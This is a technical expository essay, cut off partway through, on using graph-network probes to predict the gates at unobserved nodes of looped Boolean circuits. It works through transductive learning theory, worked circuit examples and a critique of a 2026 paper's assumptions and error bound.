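# Predicting the unobserved part of a network's computation from a sample of its nodes

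## Probes, looped computation and prediction on a fixed graph

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate computations, and a researcher studying how the network reached its answer can often observe only some of them. The question of how much of the rest can be inferred matters in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside networks. It also matters to auditors and to neuroscientists, whose electrodes record a small share of the cells in a living circuit.

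In *Statistical Guarantees for Reasoning Probes on Looped Boolean Circuits*, Kratsios, Livieri and Neuman (2026) treated this as a problem in statistical learning. They asked how well one can predict the operations at the other nodes of a network, given some information about the operations at a few. They worked with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, and fed each circuit's output back in as input for another run. Their formulation combines the probe, a tool from interpretability, with a branch of learning theory that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis started in the 1970s.

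### Hidden states and ordinary probes

Most neural networks work in layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The lists between the input and the output are called hidden states. A language model has one hidden state, often thousands of numbers long, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Training shapes these numbers indirectly, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them in advance.

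A probe is a learned map from observations of a network to a statement about its internal computation. Alain and Bengio introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They ran image classifiers on pictures whose correct class they knew, recorded the hidden state h at each layer, and fitted a separate linear classifier to predict the class from h alone. That classifier computes softmax(Wh + b), which gives a probability for each class. They chose the weight matrix W and the vector b to minimize the average loss on the pictures. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global one. They then measured how often each probe was wrong on pictures not used for fitting. The probes do not affect the network, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers at many different places.

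On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probe's error on held-out pictures fell from 99% at the input to 87% after the fourth of sixteen blocks and 31% after the last. Each layer computes its state from the one before, so it can lose information about the class but can't add any. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, when its weights were still random, and found that its layers already reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on both the hidden state and the probe, and it does not establish that the network uses what the probe finds.

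The method carried over to language models with little change. Researchers typically place one linear probe after each layer, as *LPASS* (2025) describes, and train it to predict a property they already know, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

### Looped computation

Alain and Bengio mention that people often ask whether the successive layers of a ResNet perform much the same operation, refining the result a little each time, or whether something more fundamental changes along the way. A looped computation, by construction, applies the same operations repeatedly and feeds its output or its state back in. Each pass through the loop is a round.

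A loop can run over a sequence or over depth. A recurrent neural network loops over a sequence. It processes a text one token at a time, using the same weights at every step to combine the new token with the hidden state from the previous step. A looped transformer (the transformer is the architecture behind most language models) loops over depth. It passes a single token's hidden state through the same stack of layers several times before producing the next token. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. One of his recent examples is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that applies its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44 layer applications.

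A probe's position in the Nanbeige model therefore has to be specified by round as well as by layer. A conventional transformer has one hidden state per token after layer 5, but the Nanbeige model has two, one for each round. They differ because the second round starts from the first round's output. An observer may well have only one of them.

Loops now matter in practice because developers build large language models with them. Fortune (2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra is one of these models, though OpenAI had not officially confirmed this when Raschka wrote in September 2026. Each round passes the next a list of numbers that never appears in the model's written reasoning, so anyone who wants to check those numbers has to work from the hidden states.

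### Inductive and transductive learning

Researchers who fit an ordinary probe to some inputs, such as pictures, want it to work on any new inputs of the same sort. In *Noninductive Methods of Inference*, Vapnik (2006) calls this kind of problem inductive inference and distinguishes it from a more modest kind, transductive inference. In inductive inference, one estimates a function that gives an answer for every possible input. In transductive inference, one estimates only the function's values at specific points one already has.

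*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013) describes transduction as inference "from particular to particular". The more familiar approach infers a general rule from known cases and then applies it to the cases of interest. *Transductive Inference for Estimating Values of Functions* (Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston) points out that this approach uses limited data to look for a more general solution than the problem requires.

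Suppose seven logic gates form a tree, with one at the top, two in the middle row and four at the bottom. Each gate has two inputs and is either an AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, or an XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1. The learner knows the position and connections of every gate, but only three of their types. The left gate in the middle row and one of the two gates below it are ANDs, and one of the bottom gates on the right-hand side is an XOR. The learner must predict the types of the other four gates and will not be tested on any others. In the words of *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms* (2009), "no other test example is ever considered".

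There are sixteen ways to fill in the four blanks, and the three labels alone give no reason to prefer any of them, so the learner needs an assumption about how labels relate to the graph. For example, it could give each unlabelled gate the label of the nearest labelled one. It would then label the top gate and the other bottom gate on the left as AND, and the two remaining gates on the right as XOR. This works if neighbouring gates tend to be the same type, but that isn't guaranteed for circuits in general.

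El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2014) describe the general scheme in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*. The learner receives a fixed set of m + u items without labels. It then gets the labels of m items chosen at random, with every subset of that size equally likely. It must label the other u items, and its test error is the share it gets wrong. In the tree, m is 3 and u is 4.

The labels are fixed in this scheme, and the only random step is choosing which three of the seven gates to label. There are 35 possible choices, and a transductive error guarantee holds for most of them, whereas an inductive guarantee covers items not yet drawn from a probability distribution. *Localized Complexities for Transductive Learning* (2014) identifies the way the training sample is obtained as the main statistical difference between the two settings. The *Survey on Generalization Theory for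 Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a transductive bound compares the error on the labelled items with the error on the unlabelled ones, both of which vary with the draw, whereas an inductive bound compares the training error with a fixed expected value.

Vapnik thought the great advantage of transduction was that the set of items is finite. Two rules that give the same answers on all seven gates count as one rule, even if they differ elsewhere, so there are 128 candidates before any gate is labelled and 16 after three are. He reports that in a 2001 drug-discovery competition with 1,909 labelled molecules and 634 to classify, a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) reached 74.5% accuracy in its inductive form and 82.3% in its transductive form. Transduction does not always improve accuracy. When Gammerman and colleagues separated handwritten 2s from 7s, their transductive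 method made five errors in a hundred and the ordinary support vector machine made one. They attributed this to their method's design, which gave up some accuracy to optimise the confidence it could attach to each prediction.

Graphs suit the transductive setting well because the learner can use the connections to infer something about the unlabelled nodes before it sees any labels. In *Learning from one graph*, Detering, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) call the prediction of missing labels within a single observed graph a primary use of graph convolutional networks, which compute a value for each node by repeatedly mixing the values of its neighbours. Kratsios and colleagues use such a network as their probe. Unlike El-Yaniv and Pechyony, they draw nodes with replacement, so the same gate may be drawn twice. The error they want to control is an average over all the gates, including those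 in the sample.

### Missing labels, missing activity and missing rounds

In the example above, the observer lacked only the names of four gates. If the tree runs for ten rounds, a full description consists of seven names and 70 output bits, one for each gate in each round. An observer can lack some of the names, some of the bits, or both.

**Missing labels.** The observer has all 70 bits but knows the names of only three of the seven gates. The activity of the other four may reveal their names, since a gate that receives two 1s and outputs a 1 must be the AND, whatever its neighbours are. Kratsios and colleagues study a problem of this type. In their formal set-up, the graph network receives the output bit of every gate in a given round, although their introduction describes a probe that observes only a sampled subset of nodes. The sample adds a noisy reading at each sampled node, in the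 form of a probability for each candidate gate. An ordinary probe also predicts only missing labels, but for new inputs instead of new nodes.

**Missing activity.** The observer has recorded three gates for all ten rounds and none of the other four, so 40 of the 70 bits are unknown. Neuroscientists face this problem when they record some of the neurons in a recurrent circuit and try to predict the activity of the rest, with or without knowing the wiring.

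**Missing rounds.** The observer has the outputs of all seven gates, but only for rounds 5 and 10, which leaves 56 bits unknown. The same can happen with a looped language model if its developer saves or shares only some of the intermediate states. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and record every round. The labels are then what's missing again, because the researcher has the numbers after round 2, for example, but doesn't know what they represent.

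A good result on one of these problems is little evidence of a good result on the others. Someone who knows all seven gates and the eight bits that enter the bottom row can compute every output, including those in later rounds. But correct predictions don't always identify the gates. If the candidates include OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, it differs from XOR only when both inputs are 1. If that never happens at some gate during the ten rounds, a model with the wrong gate there will still predict every bit correctly. Working back from a late round to an earlier one is also unreliable, because an AND gate that outputs 0 could have had any of three pairs of inputs. The bound that Kratsios and colleagues prove applies to predicting gates with a probe that takes in the output of every gate. It does not cover the case where some gates are unsampled, because the probe then has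 no input at exactly the nodes where it has to make a prediction.

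## A looped Boolean circuit with only some gates observed

### Why a circuit

To score a probe that predicts what each node computes, a researcher needs to know what each node really computes. Nobody has this information for a trained language model, but it is available for a Boolean circuit because whoever built the circuit chose a gate for every node.

Kratsios and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for using circuits, since they work in a tradition that treats reasoning as carrying out an algorithm or circuit step by step. The experimental branch of this tradition, neural algorithmic reasoning, tries to build neural networks that execute algorithms. Veličković and Blundell (2021) pointed out in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* that a good sorting algorithm works on lists of any length, whereas a network that has learned to sort isn't guaranteed to. One remedy they describe is to train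 the network to imitate an existing algorithm, in the strongest case by reproducing its intermediate steps.

The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* explains the usual design, in which a single processor network repeatedly updates the hidden states with the same weights. This loop can run for more steps when the problem is larger. The algorithm prescribes what the state should be after every step, so a probe has a definite target.

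*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) gives a procedure for converting essentially any circuit into a ReLU network, a common type whose units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The procedure replaces each gate with a small network that does the same job and keeps the wiring between gates. The resulting network has roughly the same shape as the circuit and, on a digital computer, reproduces it exactly. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for circuits that work with real numbers. This version covers many architectures, including transformers, and the network's error is at most twice the circuit's.

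These theorems show that networks with a circuit's structure exist, but training may not produce them. In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary ReLU networks on the complete truth tables of Boolean functions. The networks got the whole table right for about 99% of the functions. The researchers also checked whether each hidden unit took at most two different values across all the inputs, as the output of a Boolean gate must. Only about 10% of the units in the first hidden layer passed, and about 20% on average across the hidden layers.

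I would be a mistake to conclude that the other units have nothing to do with gates.

A ReLU network can compute XOR exactly by adding its two inputs and subtracting 2 when both are 1. The unit that holds the sum takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it fails the test even though the network computes XOR. The low percentages do show that one usually can't label each unit of a trained network with a gate.

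Training a network on a procedure's intermediate steps doesn't guarantee that it follows the procedure either. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined a standard network trained partly on the steps of insertion sort. On lists of 16 numbers, insertion sort needed 14 or 15 steps. When they applied the network's output decoder to its intermediate states, half of the 64 test lists came out sorted after step 4. The network's predictions of the prescribed steps were mostly wrong. An early sorted list doesn't show which procedure the network used, as they acknowledge, but it is good evidence that the network wasn't following insertion sort.

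They then built a network that converts the state of every node to one of six discrete states after each step. After training on lists of 16, it sorted lists of 128 without error and matched the prescribed states throughout. But the design supplied the result of every comparison, and the network failed on every list, even at length 16, without an extra training signal for the end of each inner loop. A result about circuits therefore applies to a trained network only if there is separate evidence that the network works like a circuit.

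### The tree and the tape

The circuit that Kratsios and colleagues study is a perfect tree. Every gate has the same number of inputs, ν, and every path from the bottom to the top has the same length, h, the tree's height. The ν^h base nodes at the bottom hold input bits and compute nothing. Every node above them is a computation node with its own gate, and the top node is the root. The gates come from a fixed, finite list and stay the same in every round.

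The input comes from a tape, a row of cells numbered from 0 that each hold one bit. A round has three steps:

- **Read:** the base nodes copy the first ν^h cells, one cell each, and the gates compute their outputs from the bottom up.
- **Shift:** every bit on the tape moves one cell along, which leaves cell 0 free.
- **Write:** the root's output goes into cell 0.

A tree of height 2 with two-input gates has four base nodes and three gates. In this example, gate a is an XOR of cells 0 and 1, gate b is an AND of cells 2 and 3, and the root r is an OR of a and b. If the tape starts as 1, 0, 1, 1, gate a receives 1 and 0 and outputs 1, gate b receives two 1s and outputs 1, and so r outputs 1. Each bit then moves to the next cell and r's output fills cell 0, so the tape now starts 1, 1, 0, 1. The last bit of the old pattern is now in cell 4, where the tree will never read it again.

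| Round | Cells 0 to 3 at the start | a (XOR) | b (AND) | r (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth round starts from the same tape as the first, so the circuit repeats the same three rounds forever. Every circuit of this size eventually enters a cycle, because four cells can hold only 16 patterns and each pattern determines the next.

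Only one new bit passes from each round to the next, and the outputs of a and b affect later rounds only through r. Kratsios and colleagues compare the loop to chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps and uses that text as further input. The loop is closer to chain-of-thought than to a looped transformer, which passes its whole hidden state to the next round.

The tree also can't compute every Boolean function of four bits in a single round. Each of its three nodes can be any of 16 two-input gates, which gives 4,096 combinations, but there are 65,536 Boolean functions of four bits. Li and colleagues prove that circuits of two-input gates can compute any Boolean function, but their circuits can reuse an input bit or its negation as often as necessary. In the looped tree, each cell feeds only one base node, and each base node feeds only one gate.

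### One graph for all the rounds

A complete diagram of a run would need a new copy of the tape and the tree for every round, so it would keep growing while the circuit ran. Arrows would lead from each round to the next, and no path would lead back to an earlier round.

Kratsios and colleagues avoid this by merging all the copies of each node, so gate a in round 1, gate a in round 2 and so on become a single node. This loses no information about the labels, because a has the same gate in every round. The merged graph has (2ν^(h+1) − ν^h − 1)/(ν − 1) nodes. In the example, that gives 11 nodes, made up of four tape cells, four base nodes and the three gates.

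Fourteen arrows connect the 11 nodes. Four lead from the tape cells to the base nodes, four from the base nodes to a and b, and two from a and b to r. One leads from r back to cell 0, and the other three lead from cell 0 to cell 1, cell 1 to cell 2, and cell 2 to cell 3. The paper also lists an arrow from cell 3 to a further cell, but that cell isn't one of the 11 nodes, and the proof omits the arrow.

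This graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path along the arrows leads from any node to any other. The tree alone has no path from a to b, since both lead only to r. In the merged graph, a path runs from a to r, through cells 0, 1 and 2 to the third base node, and then to b. Kratsios and colleagues need these paths because they measure the distance between two gates using a random walk along the arrows, and the walk has to be able to reach every gate.

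Merging does lose timing. The step from a to r happens within a round, while the step from cell 0 to cell 1 carries a bit from one round to the next. A change in a's output in round 1 can't reach b until round 4, but the merged graph shows this delay only as a path of six arrows.

### What a reading reveals

With m candidate gates, the reading at a node gives the true gate the probability η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, and divides the rest equally among the others:

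- probability of the true gate = η
- probability of each other candidate = (1 − η)/(m − 1)

Suppose η is 0.9 and the candidates are AND, OR, XOR and NAND, which outputs the opposite of AND. The reading at b then gives 0.9 to AND and about 0.033 to each of the others. The reading at a instead gives 0.9 to XOR.

The formula for the reading contains no randomness, although Kratsios and colleagues describe the reading as noisy. A second reading at b would give the same four numbers. If an instrument identified the right gate only nine times out of ten, a single result could mislead, and repeating the measurement would help. Here the largest of the four numbers always belongs to the true gate, so one reading is enough to identify it.

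That remains true for much smaller values of η. At 0.3, the true gate gets 0.3 and the others get about 0.233 each. Below 0.25, the true gate gets the smallest number, which identifies it just as well. The paper's assumptions exclude η = 0 as the case of "no certainty", but even there the true gate would be identifiable as the only one with probability zero. With four candidates, a reading is uninformative only at η = 0.25, which the assumptions allow. Almost all of the problem's difficulty therefore comes from the nodes without readings.

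The probabilities also matter because the probe has to produce a list of the same form for every gate, and its loss depends on how far that list is from the true reading. Kratsios and colleagues use the Aitchison distance, which compares the logarithms of ratios between probabilities. A list containing a zero would be infinitely far from every list without one, so they require every probability to be positive.

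Under this distance, the readings of any two different gates are √2 · ln(η(m − 1)/(1 − η)) apart when η is above 1/m. In the example this is √2 · ln 27, or about 4.66. The paper assumes that the differences between readings grow at most exponentially with the height of the tree, but under its own formula they don't grow at all for a fixed η and m. The distance also doesn't depend on what the gates do. XOR and NAND give the same output for three of the four possible input pairs, while AND and NAND never agree, yet both pairs of readings are 4.66 apart.

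### What the probe receives and what it lacks

The probe works on one round at a time. In round 1 of the example, its inputs are the outputs of a, b and r, which are all 1. The wiring between the gates is built into the probe. The researcher trains it on the readings from N independent draws, and it must then predict the reading at every computation node.

If a sample of size two draws b and r, the researcher learns that b is an AND and r is an OR, but not which gate is at a. If both draws land on b, the second adds nothing. When all three gates are equally likely to be drawn, three draws cover all of them with probability only 2/9. Kratsios and colleagues allow unequal chances, as long as every gate has some chance of being drawn and none has a disproportionately large one. They stress that N can exceed the number of gates without every gate being drawn, and that their error bound still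 holds. Because the bound applies to an average, it gives no separate guarantee for the gates that were never drawn.

The probe does not receive the base bits. This does not matter for r, because its inputs are the outputs of a and b, which the probe has. For a and b, however, the probe has only the outputs. In round 1, a produces a 1, which rules out none of the four candidates because each produces a 1 for some pair of inputs. If the probe also had the base bits, 1 and 0, it could rule out AND, but even the base bits from all three rounds would leave both XOR and NAND possible. In any binary tree of this kind, more than half of the gates are in the lowest row and have this problem.

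From round 5 onwards, the first four tape cells contain only r's last four outputs, and the probe receives r's output in every round. An observer who kept the outputs from successive rounds could therefore recover the missing bits and reconstruct everything that entered a and b. The probe can't do this because Kratsios and colleagues treat each round as a separate experiment. This also means that the loop gives the probe no additional data and enters their analysis only through the merged graph. They note that learning from feedback, where inputs depend on earlier outputs, would require further assumptions about which arrangements of gates to allow.

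## How a graph network assigns gates to unobserved nodes

Kratsios and colleagues use a graph convolutional network as their probe. Each of its layers mixes the values at connected nodes, multiplies the result by a set of weights that is the same at every node, and applies a simple function called the activation. Training adjusts the weights until the output at the sampled gates is close to the readings there, and the network then uses those weights at all the other gates.

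### Mixing the output bits

The mixing depends on a random walk on the merged graph of tape cells, base nodes and gates. At each step, the walker follows one of the arrows leaving its current node, with equal chances:

- P(i, j) = 1/(number of arrows leaving i) if an arrow leads from i to j, and 0 otherwise

The stationary distribution φ gives the share of its steps that the walker spends at each node in the long run. On a strongly connected graph, exactly one list of positive numbers satisfies both conditions:

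- φ(j) = Σᵢ φ(i)P(i, j) for every node j
- Σⱼ φ(j) = 1

In the three-gate example, a walker leaving r always goes to cell 0. At cells 0, 1 and 2 it enters the tree with probability one half and otherwise moves along the tape. Gate a sits above the first two cells, so the walker passes through a on three quarters of its trips and through b on the other quarter. Dividing each node's expected visits per trip by the total over all 11 nodes gives φ(a) = 6/39, φ(b) = 2/39 and φ(r) = 8/39.

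Chung (2005), in *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs*, used these quantities to define a Laplacian, a matrix that compares each node with its neighbours:

- Δ = Φ − (ΦP + PᵀΦ)/2

Φ has the stationary weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Pᵀ is P with rows and columns swapped. The effect of the matrix is easier to see in another form that Chung derives. If f assigns a value to every node, then

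- (Δf)(x) = ½ Σᵧ [f(x) − f(y)] · [φ(x)P(x, y) + φ(y)P(y, x)]

The product φ(x)P(x, y) is the share of all steps that go from x to y. Each node's new value is thus a weighted sum of its differences from its neighbours, with more weight on the arrows that are used more often.

The probe has values only for the gates, so it needs a smaller matrix. The gates alone are not strongly connected, and a walker that reached r would have nowhere to go. *Graph Neural Networks with Feature and Structure Aware Random Walk* warns of this problem: that paper (2021) notes that nothing then guarantees a positive or unique stationary distribution. The natural solution is to compute the Laplacian of the whole merged graph and keep only the rows and columns for the gates. Kratsios and colleagues do not spell this out, so it is an assumption, although it fits their proof, which bounds the size of the small matrix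 by that of the full one. In the example it gives 1/39 times the following entries:

| | a | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| b | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| r | −3 | −1 | 8 |

If a, b and r output 1, 0 and 1, multiplying by this matrix gives 3/39, −1/39 and 5/39.

Dropping the other eight nodes has the same effect as setting their values to 0. The two base nodes below node a can each hold 0 or 1, but the calculation treats both as 0. The full Laplacian turns a list of identical values into zeros, because no node differs from its neighbours, but the restricted Laplacian turns three 1s into 3/39, 1/39 and 4/39.

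### From mixed values to probabilities

Let H₀ be the list of output bits, with one column for each gate. Each layer except the last computes

- Hₗ₊₁ = σ(Wₗ₊₁HₗΔᵖ)

where W is a matrix of trainable weights, σ is the activation, and p sets how many steps along the graph a value can travel in one layer. The last layer only multiplies by weights. With m candidate gates it leaves m − 1 numbers at each node, which the probe converts into m probabilities.

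Two candidates keep the arithmetic short. Suppose that the only candidates are XOR and AND, and that r is now an XOR like a, while b is still an AND. If the tape starts as 0, 1, 1, 0, the gates output 1, 0 and 1, as above. Take a network with two layers, a first weight of 10, a second weight of 1, p = 1, and an activation that leaves its input unchanged. It turns the mixed values into 0.77, −0.26 and 1.28. To convert such a number z into a probability for XOR, the probe uses

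- probability of XOR = 1/(1 + e^(−√2·z))

The results are about 0.75 for a, 0.41 for b and 0.86 for r. The more likely gate is correct in all three cases, but only because these weights happen to suit this round.

If every gate outputs 0 and the activation maps 0 to 0, as ReLU does, then every later value is also 0. The probe then gives all the candidates equal probability at every gate, whatever the probe's weights. Kratsios and colleagues rely on the activation mapping 0 to 0 when they show that their probes are smooth, though their definition of the network also allows activations that don't.

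### How one reading affects the other predictions

Suppose the researcher samples only gate a, with η = 0.9, so the reading gives XOR a probability of 0.9. With two candidates and an unchanged activation, only the product of the two weights matters, and training can set it to match the reading exactly. This product then determines the predictions for b and r. The table shows the probability of XOR after training in each of three successive rounds of the same circuit.

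| Tape at the start | Outputs of a, b, r | a | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

In the first round, the probe can't reproduce the reading it trained on. It predicts both unobserved gates correctly in the second round and incorrectly in the third, although the gates and the reading at a are the same in both rounds. The predictions change because the probe has learned to associate a certain mix of output bits with XOR, and the bits at b and r differ between the two rounds.

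Another limit appears when there are more candidate gate types. With two layers and ReLU, the first layer reduces each gate to one mixed value, and the rest of the network can use only that value's sign and scale. Gates whose values have the same sign therefore get the same most likely type. In the original circuit, where r is an OR, outputs of 1, 0 and 1 make the mixed values at a and r both positive, so no choice of weights lets the probe favour XOR at a and OR at r. A third layer would mix the values again and could separate the two.

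The traffic weights make it hard to predict gates with little traffic, and the problem gets worse as the tree grows. Chung gives an example of a strongly connected graph whose stationary weights halve from one node to the next, and the weights along the tape shrink in the same way. In a binary tree of height 4, which reads 16 cells, the first gate in the bottom row has a weight of about 0.107 and the last has about 0.0000087. Each row of the Laplacian shrinks with the weight of its node, so under the hand-picked weights above, the last gate's probability of XOR would stay within 0.00004 of one half, whatever the outputs were. Larger hand-picked weights could move it further, but they would also push the probabilities for gates with more traffic towards 0 or 1.

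A normalised Laplacian, Φ^(−1/2)ΔΦ^(−1/2), would correct for the uneven traffic. Kratsios and colleagues reject it, arguing that its norm (here the largest row sum of absolute values) can grow rapidly on their graph. That concern appears to be mistaken. The normalised matrix has 1s on its diagonal, and the entry for an arrow has absolute value equal to half the arrow's traffic divided by the geometric mean of the weights at its two ends. An arrow's traffic can't exceed the weight at either end, so these entries are at most ½ in absolute value. A node has at most ν + 1 neighbours, so the absolute values in each row sum to at most (3 + ν)/2. The paper uses the same limit for the Laplacian it chose, so normalising would not have weakened that step of the proof.

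### Log-ratios and certainty

The conversion from network outputs to probabilities uses the geometry behind the Aitchison distance, which statisticians developed for data that describe shares of a whole. It starts with the centred log-ratio of each probability:

- clr(p)ᵢ = ln pᵢ − (ln p₁ + … + ln pₘ)/m

The Aitchison distance between two lists of probabilities is the straight-line distance between their centred log-ratios. Each list's m log-ratios sum to 0, so m − 1 coordinates can describe them, and the network outputs those coordinates. To recover the probabilities, the probe converts the coordinates back into m log-ratios and applies a softmax, which takes the exponential of each log-ratio and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

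With four candidates and η = 0.9, a reading has a log-ratio of 2.47 for the true gate and −0.82 for each of the others. The readings of two different gates differ by 3.30 in each of two entries, so the distance between them is 4.66, as in the earlier example.

Certainty is infinitely far from an even split because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit as the probability approaches 0. With two candidates, a probability of 0.9 is 1.55 from an even split, 0.99 is 3.25, and 0.999 is 4.88. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 covers the same distance as moving from 0.5 to about 0.91. A network with finite weights and inputs never reaches certainty, and a loss based on this distance can grow without limit when the network is confident and wrong.

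Other geometries treat certainty differently. *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (Navas, 2026) contrasts Aitchison's geometry with the Fisher–Rao geometry, in which no two lists of probabilities are more than π apart and certainty about one of two candidates is only about 1.57 from an even split. The "intrinsic uncertainty" that Kratsios and colleagues attribute to their probes therefore results partly from how they chose to measure distance.

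### Distance between gates

To describe how a probe's answers vary over the circuit, Kratsios and colleagues also need a distance between nodes. They take it from Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues (2020), in *A metric on directed graphs and Markov chains based on hitting probabilities*. Let Q(i, j) be the probability that a walker starting at i reaches j before it returns to i. The hitting-probability distance between two different nodes is

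- d(i, j) = −ln[φ(i)Q(i, j)]

and the distance from a node to itself is 0. Arrows have a direction, but this distance doesn't, because Boyd and colleagues prove that φ(i)Q(i, j) always equals φ(j)Q(j, i). They also prove that a detour through a third node is never shorter than the direct distance.

A walker leaving a or b must go to r before it can return, so Q(a, r) and Q(b, r) are both 1. To get from a to b, the walker passes through r and the tape, then enters b's side of the tree before a's with probability ¼.

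| Pair | φ(i)Q(i, j) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| a and r | 6/39 | ln 6.5 = 1.87 |
| b and r | 2/39 | ln 19.5 = 2.97 |
| a and b | 6/39 × ¼ = 1/26 | ln 26 = 3.26 |

Both a and b feed directly into r, but b is much further from r than a is because fewer walkers pass through b. The distance from a to b is only slightly greater than the distance between b and r, even though the shortest path from a to b has six arrows. Boyd and colleagues present this insensitivity to path length as an advantage, because it captures something that older distances miss.

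The distance is a poor guide to a gate's position in a circuit, because a walker that leaves a gate must pass through every gate between that gate and the root before it can return. A gate is therefore as far from its parent as from the root, however many levels lie between them. In the tree of height 4, the first gate in the bottom row is 2.23 from every gate above it on its path to the root, while the last gate in that row is 11.65 from every gate on its own path, although their places in the wiring differ only in being at opposite ends of the row.

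### Whether nearby gates are similar

Kratsios and colleagues require a probe's output to vary smoothly over the graph. If h(v) is the list of probabilities at gate v, there must be a constant C such that

- Aitchison distance between h(v) and h(w) ≤ C · d(v, w) for all gates v and w

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. According to the paper, it means that nearby nodes have similar gate distributions, which makes a graph convolutional network a suitable probe. The proof requires the true readings to satisfy the same condition.

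The condition restricts the assignments only if C is small enough. In the example with four candidate gates, there are 64 ways to assign gates to a, b and r. The readings of any two different gates are 4.66 apart, and the closest two nodes, a and r, are 1.87 apart. If C is 2.5, all 64 assignments are allowed, because 2.5 × 1.87 is more than 4.66. If C is 2, a and r must have the same gate, which leaves 16 assignments. If C is 1.5, all three nodes must have the same gate, which leaves four.

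The paper sets the constant for the readings at the largest difference between any two of them, which is at least 4.66 here. It also shows that different gates in any circuit of this kind are at least 1 apart. The constant times the distance between two gates is therefore never less than the difference between their readings, so every assignment meets the condition, even one that chooses each gate at random. The argument for the probe's output is similar. It bounds how far any output can be from the answer for all-zero bits, doubles that bound to cover two gates, and again uses the minimum distance of 1. The condition gives the error proof the finite constant it needs, but it doesn't support the claim that nearby gates are similar, because neither argument compares neighbouring gates with distant ones.

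The usual case for graph networks rests on that claim. A graph is homophilic if connected nodes tend to be alike, and *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes standard graph networks as implicitly assuming homophily. A common measure of homophily is the share of connections that join two nodes with the same label. In the circuit with an XOR, an AND and an OR, that share is zero. If a circuit's builder picked each gate independently and with equal chances from four candidates, the share would average one quarter.

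The layer that Kratsios and colleagues use doesn't fit the assumption particularly well either. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced a widely used layer for undirected graphs, which connects each node to itself and then takes a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. For the three gates with outputs 1, 0 and 1, this layer gives 0.91, 0.41 and 0.74, moving gate b's value from 0 towards that of its neighbour r. The Laplacian instead gives b a negative value, further from r's than the original 0. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) uses a Laplacian to preserve differences that averaging would blur when neighbours have different labels. *Graph Contrastive Learning under Heterophily via Graph Filters* (2023) describes the Laplacian as magnifying the differences between nodes in a neighbourhood.

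Kratsios and colleagues support their choice of network by citing Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021). *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* argues that these networks can work well without homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. Ma and colleagues tested an ordinary graph convolutional network on two benchmark graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, where fewer than a quarter of connections join nodes of the same class. After some tuning, it classified 68.0% of nodes correctly on Chameleon and 54.5% on Squirrel, compared with 66.3% and 50.6% for the best of the methods designed for such graphs. They found that accuracy depends on whether nodes of the same class have similar neighbourhoods, which is possible even if their neighbours belong to different classes.

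Some circuits meet that requirement. For example, a tree that checks whether two binary numbers are equal can have a bottom row of XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs match, and AND gates everywhere above. Every XNOR then feeds an AND. The theorem covers arbitrary assignments of gates, which have no such pattern.

Homophily still helps in practice. *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared six graph networks on five datasets and found that nodes resembling their neighbours tended to be easier to classify, even when such nodes were rare. For the other nodes, the networks often computed the information needed for a correct answer but did not use it, and retraining only the final classification layer could recover it. This retraining requires labels that show how the information relates to the classes. In a circuit, those labels would have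 to come from the sampled gates, and they would help with an unsampled gate only if the information relates to its class in the same way.

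## The error bound for unobserved nodes and its proof

A probe can match the readings at the sampled gates and still be wrong about the others. Theorem 3.1 of Kratsios and colleagues bounds the difference between a probe's average loss on the sampled gates and its average loss over the whole circuit, and they describe this bound as independent of the circuit's size. Their proof fails because it depends on placing all the gates along a line while roughly preserving the distances between them, which is impossible for large circuits. A much simpler argument gives a bound that doesn't depend on circuit size, and it is useful as long as the probe has few adjustable weights.

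### What the theorem bounds

The theorem concerns a single round and the readings from N independent draws. Let w(v) be the chance that the researcher gives gate v in each draw, and Q(v) the reading there. If h is a probe, J(h(v), Q(v)) is its loss at v, for example the Aitchison distance between its prediction and the reading. The theorem uses a snowflaked loss, which is J raised to a power α between 0 and 1, and compares two averages:

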